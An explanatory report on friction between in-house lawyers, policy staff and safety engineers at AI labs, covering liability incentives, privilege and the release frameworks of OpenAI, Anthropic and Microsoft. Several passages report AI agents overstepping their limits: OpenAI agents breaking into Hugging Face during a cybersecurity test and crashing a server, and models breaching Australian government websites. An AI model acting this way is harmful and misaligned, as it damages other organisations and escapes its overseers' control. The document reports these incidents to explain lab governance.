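# Tensions between lawyers and engineers in AI labs over safety, policy and release decisions

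## Who are the lawyers, policy staff and engineers, and what does each answer for?

AI labs are companies that train large AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Before a lab releases a model, its staff must decide which dangers to test for, how much of the results to publish and whether the model is safe enough to sell. Engineers and researchers run the tests, but lawyers and policy staff also have a say in these decisions, and the groups often interpret the same result differently. Some of their disagreements have become public through court cases, leaked documents and press reports.

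The word "policy" is confusing because labs use it for two separate jobs. Product policy staff write and apply the rules on what a model may do and how customers may use it. Government affairs staff represent the company to legislators and regulators and in public debate.

### What each group does

In-house counsel are lawyers the company employs, and the general counsel heads their department. Job adverts describe their work in fairly good detail, but show only what a company wants from the role. The person hired may have more or less influence than the advert suggests.

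Much of the lawyers' work is turning laws into requirements that engineers can build. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* does this for laws such as the EU AI Act and the UK Online Safety Act. Anthropic's *Safety & Security Counsel* advises on the rules for users, when to suspend an account, outside testing, and sensitive cases involving the police, regulators or the press. This lawyer also works out whom the company must notify when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, Litigation & Regulatory* (2026) handles lawsuits and investigations, and its *Counsel, Corporate* prepares board meetings and minutes.

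For these lawyers, failure means a lost lawsuit, a fine, a missed reporting deadline, or an email that sounds terrible to a jury. They report within the legal department. The corporate lawyer reports to an associate general counsel, and a copyright specialist at OpenAI reports to the deputy general counsel for competition, policy and privacy. The general counsel usually reports to the chief executive.

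Product policy staff decide which uses of AI products are allowed. Anthropic's *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* manages teams that do this for child safety, election integrity and radicalisation, among other areas. Its *Product Policy Manager, Frontier Risk* reviews new products for possible misuse before release, designs special tests where the standard ones do not fit, and recommends safeguards. Product policy rules can be too loose to prevent harm, or so tight that they block a nurse or a security researcher with a good reason to ask. At Anthropic these staff belong to the Safeguards organisation, which also builds the systems that detect misuse. They sit outside the legal department, but the person responsible for updating the public Usage Policy has to take changes through the legal, policy, communications and product teams.

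Government affairs staff answer for the company's standing with lawmakers and regulators. Chris Lehane leads OpenAI's team, which it calls global affairs. One regional head, Sanghyun Lee, handled public policy and government relations across Australia, Japan, Korea, India and Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). The region was demanding, as OpenAI had to apologise in October 2026 after its models breached Australian government websites. OpenAI has also been expanding its policy team, which Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, linked to bipartisan efforts across the United States to regulate AI. Government affairs staff fail if a law passes that the company considers unworkable, or if a legislator stops believing what the staff tell them.

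Communications is closely related to policy work, and the division between the two changes. After OpenAI's communications chief left in January 2026, Lehane ran that team as well, so for most of the year one executive was responsible for both lobbying and the company's public image. According to *'Most profound shift of our lifetime'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI then hired Jill Hazelbaker from Uber to take over in early December, in a role that covers reputation, brand and public trust. She reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

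Safety staff are the engineers, researchers and investigators who test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards or review misuse. They answer for dangers that their tests miss and safeguards that fail. Product engineers build the features that customers pay for and keep the service fast and running, so they answer for late launches and outages. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* job combines both sets of goals. The person in this job gets safety classifiers (smaller models that screen traffic for forbidden requests) ready for each launch, on "aggressive timelines" according to the advert, and has to weigh robustness against computing capacity, delay for the user and the rate of false alarms. Disputes over safety and speed can therefore take place entirely among engineers.

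Who safety staff report to differs between labs and changes often, so any claim about a lab's reporting lines needs a date. In July 2026, OpenAI announced the departure of one of its top safety and policy executives, part of a run of exits described in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026).

Some policy staff have also worked as lawyers. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, came from a law firm, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*. A lobbying disclosure by Anthropic lists Rachel Appleton, formerly counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee, as one of its lobbyists. Whether someone is the company's lawyer depends on their role rather than their law degree, but a single role can combine legal and policy work. In OpenAI's *Counsel, AI Policy* post, a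 lawyer analyses proposed laws and then helps global affairs decide what the company should say about them.

### Whose lawyer?

An engineer who takes a concern to in-house counsel is talking to the lab's lawyer, not their own. The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct, which states adopt in their own versions. *Materials for PLR Presentation*, by Matthews and Rossi, reprints Rule 1.13, under which a lawyer for an organisation represents the organisation itself, which acts through people authorised to speak for it. Its sample script for staff interviews has the lawyer say, "I do not represent you personally."

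The rule also covers serious wrongdoing. It applies when a lawyer knows, in a matter they are working on, that someone at the company is breaking the law in a way that could be attributed to the company, or is violating a legal duty to the company. If substantial injury to the company is likely, the lawyer must act in the company's best interest, which normally means reporting the matter to more senior people and, if necessary, to the board. If the board insists on a clear violation of law, or fails to deal with it in time, and the lawyer reasonably believes that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, the lawyer may tell outsiders as much as is needed to prevent that injury. This permission does not cover what a lawyer learns while investigating an alleged violation for the company or defending it against a claim. A lawyer who believes the company fired them for reporting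 upwards must make sure the board knows about the firing.

Injury, throughout, means injury to the company. If a release is lawful but might hurt strangers, the duty to report upwards does not arise.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, gives lawyers less freedom to speak outside the company. The State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* contains the same duty to report upwards but forbids lawyers to reveal client confidences outside the company while doing so. If the board does not act, the lawyer can keep pressing or resign. A separate rule permits, but does not require, a lawyer to speak out to prevent a criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. A reckless but legal product launch would not qualify. The D.C. Bar also declined to adopt the model rule's wider permission. Under California's official comments, decisions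 on policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk", are not the lawyer's to make. The lawyer may still take a sufficiently important matter to the board even if no law is being broken, so in-house counsel who think a launch is dangerous can raise it there but do not have to.

How often lawyers use it may depend on whom they see as the client. A company can only speak through people, usually its senior managers, and its lawyers can easily slip into representing those managers instead. Simon (2016) calls this the "Managerialist Fallacy" in *Duties to Organizational Clients*. In a lab, it would mean assuming that a June launch is in the company's interest because the chief executive wants one. Simon doesn't expect the professional rules to help much, and in a heading he describes Rule 1.13 as irrelevant "at best".

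### An email about a failed test

Discovery and attorney-client privilege shape what people in labs are willing to write down. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's internal documents and testimony. Attorney-client privilege is the main exception, and it lets a party withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice.

An engineer might find that, in three of fifty attempts, a model explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen. If the engineer emails the result to a product manager and someone later sues the company, the email is open to discovery because nobody was asking for legal advice. Copying in a lawyer would probably not change that. If the engineer instead writes in confidence to in-house counsel to ask whether the company has to report the result to a regulator, that email is very likely privileged. The privilege doesn't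 cover the result itself, so an opponent can still demand the test log or ask the engineer under oath what the model did.

The distinction comes from *Upjohn v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision that Matthews and Rossi also reprint. Lawyers for a drug company had sent its foreign managers a questionnaire about payments to officials abroad, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. A lower court had limited privilege to the few people who direct the company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because lower-level employees often have the information a lawyer needs. But it held that privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so the tax authorities could still question the employees.

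The privilege belongs to the company, so the engineer cannot stop the company from later giving the engineer's email to prosecutors. The company cannot always withhold the email either, because courts lift privilege under the crime-fraud exception when a client used legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

### From training to release

A lab trains a model, tests it, adds safeguards, reviews the result, publishes a report, launches the model and then watches how people use it. The steps overlap, and lawyers get involved early. Anthropic's *Research Counsel* advises on training data and stays involved through evaluation and launch, while OpenAI's *Counsel, Product (Research)* works with researchers while they are still planning the model.

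Safety staff have the main responsibility for testing. They work from the company's published safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each level requires. Enforcement analysts at Anthropic also check models against the company's safety and policy standards before and after launch. If a test reveals a problem, safety staff may retrain the model or put a classifier in front of it, and product policy staff decide what the classifier should block.

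In the review that follows, product policy staff assess how people might misuse the product, in-house counsel assess the legal questions, product engineers argue for what they have built, and at some labs a committee makes the final decision. The lab publishes a system card with the model, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Safety staff supply most of the content, but in-house counsel have good reason to read every line because a regulator or a plaintiff can quote it against the company.

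On launch day, Anthropic's program manager for safeguards runs what the company calls a war room, with go/no-go decisions on deployment and a rollback plan. During the monitoring that follows, investigators look for misuse, product policy staff revise rules that affect people they weren't meant to, and lawyers return when a case calls for a law-enforcement referral (a voluntary report to the police about a user who may harm someone). Government affairs staff work beforehand on the laws that govern this process and explain any failures to governments afterwards, but they have no fixed place in it.

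### Three kinds of risk

Suppose safety staff find three faults in a model the week before launch. It reproduces whole song lyrics on request, makes a cruel joke about a well-known politician, and very occasionally gives correct help with one step in making a nerve agent. The lyrics are a legal risk because they could bring a copyright suit, though nobody would get hurt. The joke is a reputational risk because it would quickly make the news, though it probably breaks no US law. The nerve-agent answer is a risk of harm, possibly on a terrible scale, but releasing the model might not violate any statute, and the press wouldn't report the answer unless someone outside the lab found it.

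If the company has time to fix only one fault, each group's job would lead it to choose a different one. Over a longer period the risks of harm, lawsuits and bad press are connected, since a death brings lawsuits and reporters. Sometimes all three arise at once. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during training. *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026) singled out the episode among the year's public controversies. An intrusion like that harms another company, invites legal claims and makes news on the same day.

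### What outsiders can know about internal disputes

Public knowledge of these arguments rests on sources of very uneven strength.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court findings | What a judge or jury decided after weighing evidence | They cover only the questions the parties raised, and early rulings often assume the plaintiff's account for argument's sake |
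| Sworn testimony | What one person says they saw or heard, under penalty of perjury | Memory fades, and witnesses often repeat what others told them |
| Leaked documents | What somebody wrote at the time | The leaker chose them, and the reply may be missing |
| Company statements | The official position; strong evidence when the company admits a fault | Staff write them to protect the company |
| Complaints in lawsuits | What the plaintiff alleges | An opponent's lawyers wrote them, and no court has tested them yet |
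| Anonymous reporting | What a journalist's sources say | Readers cannot judge the source's motive or position |

A source can be more reliable on some points than on others. If a witness swears that a colleague said the lawyers had approved a launch, that is solid evidence that the colleague said it, but much weaker evidence that the lawyers approved. The Straits Times relied on one unnamed source for Lee's departure, which is reasonable for a personnel move but would be weak support for a theory about why Lee left.

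Outsiders learn of a dispute when someone sues, leaks, testifies or resigns publicly. They do not hear of it when a safety engineer objects, counsel agrees and the launch slips by two weeks, or when the engineer objects, loses and stays in the job. The known cases therefore cannot show how often lawyers and engineers clash or who usually wins, and it is unclear which way they are skewed.

The lawyers' side is the least documented. California law requires a lawyer to preserve a client's secrets "at every peril to himself or herself", and the State Bar of California extends that duty to information the lawyer acquires through the work, whatever its source. An engineer who leaves a lab may be able to describe an argument with the legal department, but the lawyer involved generally cannot respond unless the company consents.

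## Why do they judge the same risk differently?

A lawyer and an engineer can look at the same test result, agree on how bad the harm would be, and still give opposite advice. One reason is that safety staff try to minimise harm to people, while in-house counsel try to minimise what the company may have to pay. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when a step that makes the product safer also produces evidence against the company.

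According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, that conflict can lead companies and insurers to favor lawyers over safety engineers in order to limit liability, and to bury an investigation's findings so that nobody can use them as proof of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, but the paper argues that AI is unlikely to be an exception.

### Written knowledge of a hazard

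Engineers write a fault down as a first step in fixing it, so that colleagues can reproduce the failure, check that a repair works and look the problem up later. A litigator sees the same document as evidence that the company knew about the fault. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI systems, points out that US product liability law has long let plaintiffs use a manufacturer's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove that it knew about a danger or could have foreseen it.

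Juries may also punish a company for having analyzed the risk. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, recalls the uproar when it emerged that Ford had weighed costs against benefits and decided against an eleven-dollar safety change to the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. They awarded punitive damages (money meant to punish, on top of compensation) more often when the company had systematically compared the risk with the cost of reducing it. They were answering a survey, not sitting through a trial, so the size of the effect in a real courtroom is uncertain.

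*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) later blamed the courts' hostility to such analyses for General Motors' failure to think systematically about product safety. The company's 2014 recall over faulty ignition switches had exposed that failure. This is one scholar's explanation of what went wrong at one company, and it is much harder to test than the behaviour of mock jurors.

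### A worked example

In an invented example, a model has a fault with a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm to the public if nobody looks for it. If the harm occurs, a company that never tested for the fault has to pay $20 million. If the company tests for the fault and fixes it, the chance of harm falls to 2%, but the company would have to pay $100 million if the harm still occurred, because it knew about the danger. Expected liability is the chance of harm multiplied by what the company would pay, and expected harm is the same chance multiplied by $200 million.

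| Choice | Chance of harm | Company pays if harm occurs | Expected liability | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | 10% | $20m | $2m | $20m |
| Test, fix, then release | 2% | $100m | $2m | $4m |
| Test, then release unfixed | 10% | $100m | $10m | $20m |

If the company considers only liability, it has no reason to prefer testing, and the cost of the tests and the delay will discourage it from testing. Testing and fixing the problems found would reduce the expected harm to the public by $16 million.

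The bottom row shows why a lawyer might object to a test that an engineer considers harmless. Suppose the lawyer thinks the engineers have only an even chance of fixing the fault before the launch date, and expects the company to launch even if they fail. Starting the test then carries an expected liability of $6 million, halfway between $2 million and $10 million, which is three times the liability of never testing.

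The result reverses if courts punish companies for failing to test. If the untested company had to pay $60 million, its expected liability would be $6 million, compared with $2 million for testing and fixing, and the lawyer and the engineer would give the same advice. But the company with an even chance of fixing the fault would expect to pay $6 million whether or not it tested, so it would still have no financial reason to test. A penalty for not testing therefore works best on companies that expect to act on what they find or are willing to postpone the launch.

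The least realistic assumption is that the company still pays $100 million after a fix. A company that found a fault and did its best to repair it can argue that it took reasonable care, and Viscusi set out to study jury hostility towards companies that had decided against a safety improvement. If the company paid $50 million after a fix, its expected liability would fall to $1 million, and the lawyer would favour testing even if courts were lenient about ignorance.

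Some scholars think the law is already closer to the $60 million version, though a lawyer advising on a launch can't be sure a jury would agree. *Operational Agency* cites the principle that sellers must know what reasonable testing would have revealed, and a ruling that holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what companies can be said to know, argues that releasing a high-stakes AI system without any validation would be evidence of a gross departure from the field's norms. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), AI companies that publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards strengthen the case that reasonable care means meeting those standards.

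### Reports that nobody writes

The most detailed evidence on what lawyers do with written findings comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with break-ins to company networks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations, because if a client carried out only three of nine and was then attacked again, a plaintiff could point to the six it had ignored.

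The investigators thought the lack of a written report left clients less safe. IT managers lost the document they would have used to ask for a bigger budget, and lawyers often garbled technical advice when they passed it on. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the client had behaved well, so the worst failures tended to be the least documented. Many of the lawyers answered that an oral briefing was enough, but a few wanted recommendations in writing.

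The problem is less severe for tests that companies run before anything has gone wrong, which more closely resemble a lab's pre-release testing. Privilege rarely protects these tests. A court refused to let the health insurer Premera Blue Cross withhold technology audits it had done before a 2015 breach, because the audits were ordinary business even though lawyers had supervised them. Some of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed toned down alarming assessments, and one had asked for an assessment with terrible findings to remain a draft. But most interviewees thought companies were unlikely to stop testing, because the benefits of better security far outweighed the legal risk.

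The study can't show how common any of these practices are, and it left out in-house general counsel. AI labs also publish many of their own test results in system cards, a practice few of these lawyers would recommend. The study is probably a better guide to how a lab would investigate an incident than to whether it would test a model.

### Probabilities and verdicts

Engineers report failure rates. If a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, an engineer still can't say that it always refuses. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of requests, which here is 1%. A larger test with no failures would give a lower limit. At a 1% failure rate, a million such requests from users would produce 10,000 dangerous answers.

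Lawyers usually need a yes or no answer to questions such as whether the company broke the law, has to notify a regulator, or took reasonable care. An engineer sees cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% as a tenfold improvement, but it may change nothing legally, either because a statute bans the output altogether or because 1% was already good enough.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because lawyers often estimate probabilities, mainly of losing a case, and negligence law itself balances risk against cost. However, the people who do that balancing in court may do it badly. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that almost 500 jury-eligible people made especially large errors about accidents that were unlikely but involved very large losses. State judges did better and were less inclined to expect zero risk. Catastrophic AI risks have the profile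 that the mock jurors found hardest, so counsel may have good reason to distrust an argument from small probabilities even when the engineer's arithmetic is right.

Differences in vocabulary make this worse. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study conducted with lawyers on medical AI tools, notes that law and computer science use terms differently and that lawyers may not understand what AI systems can do. For example, an engineer might write in a test report that a classifier "discriminates well", meaning that it is good at telling two categories apart. A lawyer may read this as a reference to unlawful discrimination and worry that the report could be used as evidence against the lab.

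### Harms without precedent

Lawyers estimate what a claim might cost by looking for similar cases. They can find plenty for a copyright claim, but no comparable judgment for a model that helps somebody spread a pathogen. Insurance has the same gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI-related losses seen so far, but it calls catastrophic risks "another story".

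A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns. Once the harm from a disaster exceeds that amount, the company pays no more however much worse the disaster gets. A lawyer who looked only at liability would give too little weight to the largest disasters, even if they could predict them perfectly.

A study of bias testing shows how a familiar legal risk can take priority over a less familiar one. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, four of them in legal or policy roles, about using data on race, gender and similar traits to check products for bias. Privacy law had a clear rule, to collect no more data than necessary, and this easily took precedence over fairness testing, which was still largely experimental. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and some financial services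 had direct access to data on race, so most did not try to test for racial bias. One practitioner in social media said that people asked "Where's race?" at every assessment.

### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

These pressures don't determine what a particular lawyer will do. For *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000), Nelson and Nielsen interviewed 42 in-house lawyers at 22 large US corporations and sorted them by how they described their work. About 17% were "cops", who kept to legal advice and policed the business. Half were "counsel", who mixed legal advice with business and ethical judgment. The remaining third were "entrepreneurs", who put business goals first and used the law to reach them. In a lab, a cop might tell the launch team that a release would break the law and offer no further advice. Counsel might say that a lawful release was still a bad idea, and an entrepreneur would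 look for a legal way to launch on time.

The percentages are rough because Nelson and Nielsen put anyone who didn't clearly fit another type under "counsel", only part of the sample was random, and the same lawyer often played different roles on different days.

The interviews also help explain why lawyers soften their advice. Eighteen of the 42 lawyers said they promoted the legal department to their colleagues, and 13 of those admitted this affected the advice they gave. They worried that managers who expected a refusal would go to a more lenient lawyer or stop asking. Half of the lawyers said business staff usually make the final decision on whether to take a legal risk. Ten of the 11 lawyers in top management said they made that decision themselves, compared with 35% of the others. A lab's general counsel may therefore be able to stop a launch that a product lawyer can only object to.

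Nelson and Nielsen did their fieldwork in the 1990s at banks, manufacturers and other established companies. *The In-House Counsel Movement*, from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, reports that in-house lawyers have gained power and prestige since then. The three roles probably apply to AI labs better than the proportions of lawyers in each do.

### From a legal rule to a checkbox

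Engineers seldom read statutes, so they mostly know the law through their company's lawyers and compliance staff, who interpret it for them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up professional human resources departments. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, use her work to explain "symbolic compliance". Vague laws encourage companies to set up procedures. Courts then treat those procedures as evidence of due diligence, even if the companies' practices haven't changed, so companies help set the standard that courts apply to them.

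Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, found something similar in privacy. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) used ethnographic research among technologists and lawyers to study why chief privacy officers' strong commitments did not spread through technology companies. The fieldwork for a later book, *Industry Unbound*, lasted nearly four years. Waldman told TeachPrivacy that at two companies the official privacy assessment had shrunk to a small chart on the engineers' desks, and that the instruction at one of them was to "just check 'no'" in every box. The lawyers and privacy staff responsible for the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who don't understand privacy.

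Engineers also had reasons to leave privacy alone. In *Digging Deeper into Privacy on the Ground*, from IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals, Waldman recalled engineers and designers who agreed that privacy was important but said "that's not my job". Each side had left the thinking to the other, and a release checklist at an AI lab could fail in the same way. However, labs have specialists to test for dangerous capabilities, while these companies relied on busy product engineers to assess their own work.

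Engineers value some legal requirements more than others. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), researchers asked practitioners how they would put the requirements of the EU AI Act into practice. The practitioners prioritized duties that protected users or helped their own development work, and regarded duties to verify and document compliance as box-ticking. A lawyer may value those duties most, because a test is of little use in court if the company can't prove it ran it.

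### What AI practitioners report

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in industry, a label that covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Technical staff often lacked the training to explain their test results to compliance staff and managers. People with a background in law or ethics struggled to turn policies into instructions that engineers could follow.

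Timing causes friction too. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), found that this testing typically happened only after development was complete. Findings that required a redesign met resistance because of the rework and delay. In organisations with regulatory duties, red teams often tested only for the minimum that outside authorities had set. Interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that ownership of AI governance was unclear and that auditors and internal teams sometimes put approval ahead of a rigorous assessment.

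Little of this research directly addresses lawyers in AI labs. Most of the studies in the review, whose search ended in August 2025, looked at older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues list legal teams, policy staff and executives among the groups that researchers have neglected, and name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that need study. The communication problems probably exist there too, since they come from differences in professional training. Complaints about understaffing may apply less to companies with large safety teams.

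### Cautious lawyers and impatient engineers

Lawyers can also be the ones who hold a company back. French supermarket chains hired in-house counsel after the state passed laws to protect suppliers from unsustainable price cuts. According to *Cop or Consigliere?*, a study of the industry, when commercial staff resisted the legal department's rules, the lawyers accused them of breaking the law and pressed them with the threat of prosecution. Some of the lawyers Nelson and Nielsen interviewed had similar complaints about business colleagues. One said they "just want to get their deal done and get their bonus".

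Staff who work on AI safety and fairness often cite legal risk to persuade colleagues. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners use current and expected regulation to win support inside the company, and that this works particularly well where legal and compliance departments are already established. A product manager who doubts that a rare failure matters may still postpone a launch to avoid an investigation. In that situation, the lawyer's concern with liability strengthens the safety engineer's case.

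Engineers have strong reasons to ship, since a finding that forces a redesign can set them back months. A team under pressure can also persuade itself that a risk is low enough by arguing that the test was too harsh, that real users will behave differently, or that a 2% failure rate is close enough to the 1% target. It has much less room for such arguments when a lawyer reads the law as a flat ban.

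## Who decides whether a model is released?

When a lawyer reads the law as a flat ban and an engineer offers a failure rate of 1%, someone has to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules on who decides. At all three, staff assess the model and senior executives make the decision. The companies differ in who can stop the executives and in whether anyone above them hears from staff who objected.

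The rules cover only the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Disputes about song lyrics or cruel jokes go through ordinary legal and product policy review instead. Lawyers may therefore have more power over a launch than their small role in these documents suggests.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards while still in development.

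OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving the release, testing further or adding stronger protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice.

OpenAI (2025) described the role of its board's Safety and Security Committee as oversight of major releases, which could mean anything from reading a summary to stopping a launch. The company's restructuring in October 2025 made the committee's powers clearer. Before allowing the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, has tracked since. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, can require safeguards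 or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not its shareholders' returns.

The committee has delayed models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee's requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the delays happened, though he was describing his own committee's work. The reasons for the delays are not public. The count of two formal requests probably understates the committee's influence, since a director can also slow a launch by asking for more data.

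Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do more than this. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who was not also on the company's board.

A committee that reviews releases can also miss decisions that come earlier. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. Nobody was proposing a release, so no release decision came up. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

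OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The company had found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the division of roles may change.

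OpenAI's lawyers have a clearer role in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The legal department runs the process for updating the framework and decides which updates are necessary. The general counsel, the chief compliance officer and several heads of safety and security can propose changes. Legal and compliance reviews check that staff follow the framework, but the framework doesn't give lawyers a vote on a release.

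So the lawyers manage the document that regulators can enforce, and the safety advisers oversee the one that OpenAI describes as going further. Not For Private Gain calls the legal document a watered-down version. Among other things, it lacks the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches Critical capability. OpenAI says the document covers baseline legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework covers the company's own practices. Both descriptions can be true, but a manager with a launch date to meet still has a reason to treat the narrower document as the real obligation.

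### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts first draft a Risk Report on the company's models. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the officer receive the report and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

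They must then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. An engineer who loses the argument can therefore expect the objection to reach the people who oversee the chief executive.

The board and the trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the Risk Report if a major reason for the decision is what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models are already dangerous. Suppose a new model could help a small team make a known chemical weapon. The chief executive and the officer can approve it on their own if their reason is that the safeguards work, but not if a major reason is that a competitor already sells something just as capable.

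This rule is sensible, since "everyone else is doing it" is the argument that commercial pressure is most likely to produce. Its weak point is the word "major", because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and so may end up deciding whether someone else should make a decision.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each launch. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the same internal criticism and board notification for that analysis as for a Risk Report. Between reports, the policy's main check on a launch is the officer's approval. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or whom the officer reports to.

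The policy doesn't mention the general counsel. Legal considerations affect the public version of a Risk Report, from which Anthropic may redact material to meet legal obligations or protect trade secrets. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see it, but Anthropic narrowed the group, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions, so fewer people can now compare the full text with the public version.

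*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic (2026) has since given the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. An outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version.

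### Microsoft

Microsoft has far more products to review than the two labs, and it varies the review according to risk. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week. Staff answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and the answers determine which requirements apply. People who aren't experts can therefore start the process, but a mistaken answer can lead to a less demanding review for a risky product. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on the answers.

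Some products also need a sensitive-use review by the Office of Responsible AI, a central team that advises product engineers and those who build systems for particular customers. A product needs this review if foreseeable use or misuse could do one of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, such as access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
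- restrict human rights, for example through cameras that could discourage people from assembling in public

A system that ranks hospital patients for treatment would qualify under the first test, even if the underlying model had passed every weapons and hacking evaluation. The office handled more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026, about a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. Nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. These figures measure the office's workload but not how many products it changed or stopped.

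Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also describes a stricter category of "restricted uses", which the office defines and which usually carry specific limits on development or deployment. According to the report, the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, attacks the systems that Microsoft designates as high risk. Developers of other products generally do their own red teaming, and the results are reviewed before launch.

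The Responsible AI Council supervises the programme. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales, and its two leaders are Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and a lawyer, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. This puts a lawyer and an engineer on an equal footing at the top, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does in its published rules. But the Council holds its oversight meetings quarterly, so it can't be judging 48 products a week. Smith and Scott are more likely to settle disagreements over general policy than over a particular launch.

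Microsoft applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same title, to its most advanced models. Staff run standard tests during training, after training and before release. If a model shows frontier capabilities, they examine it more closely and score it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. A high or critical score leads to further review and stronger safeguards, and staff then test the model again. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if staff can't reduce the risk enough.

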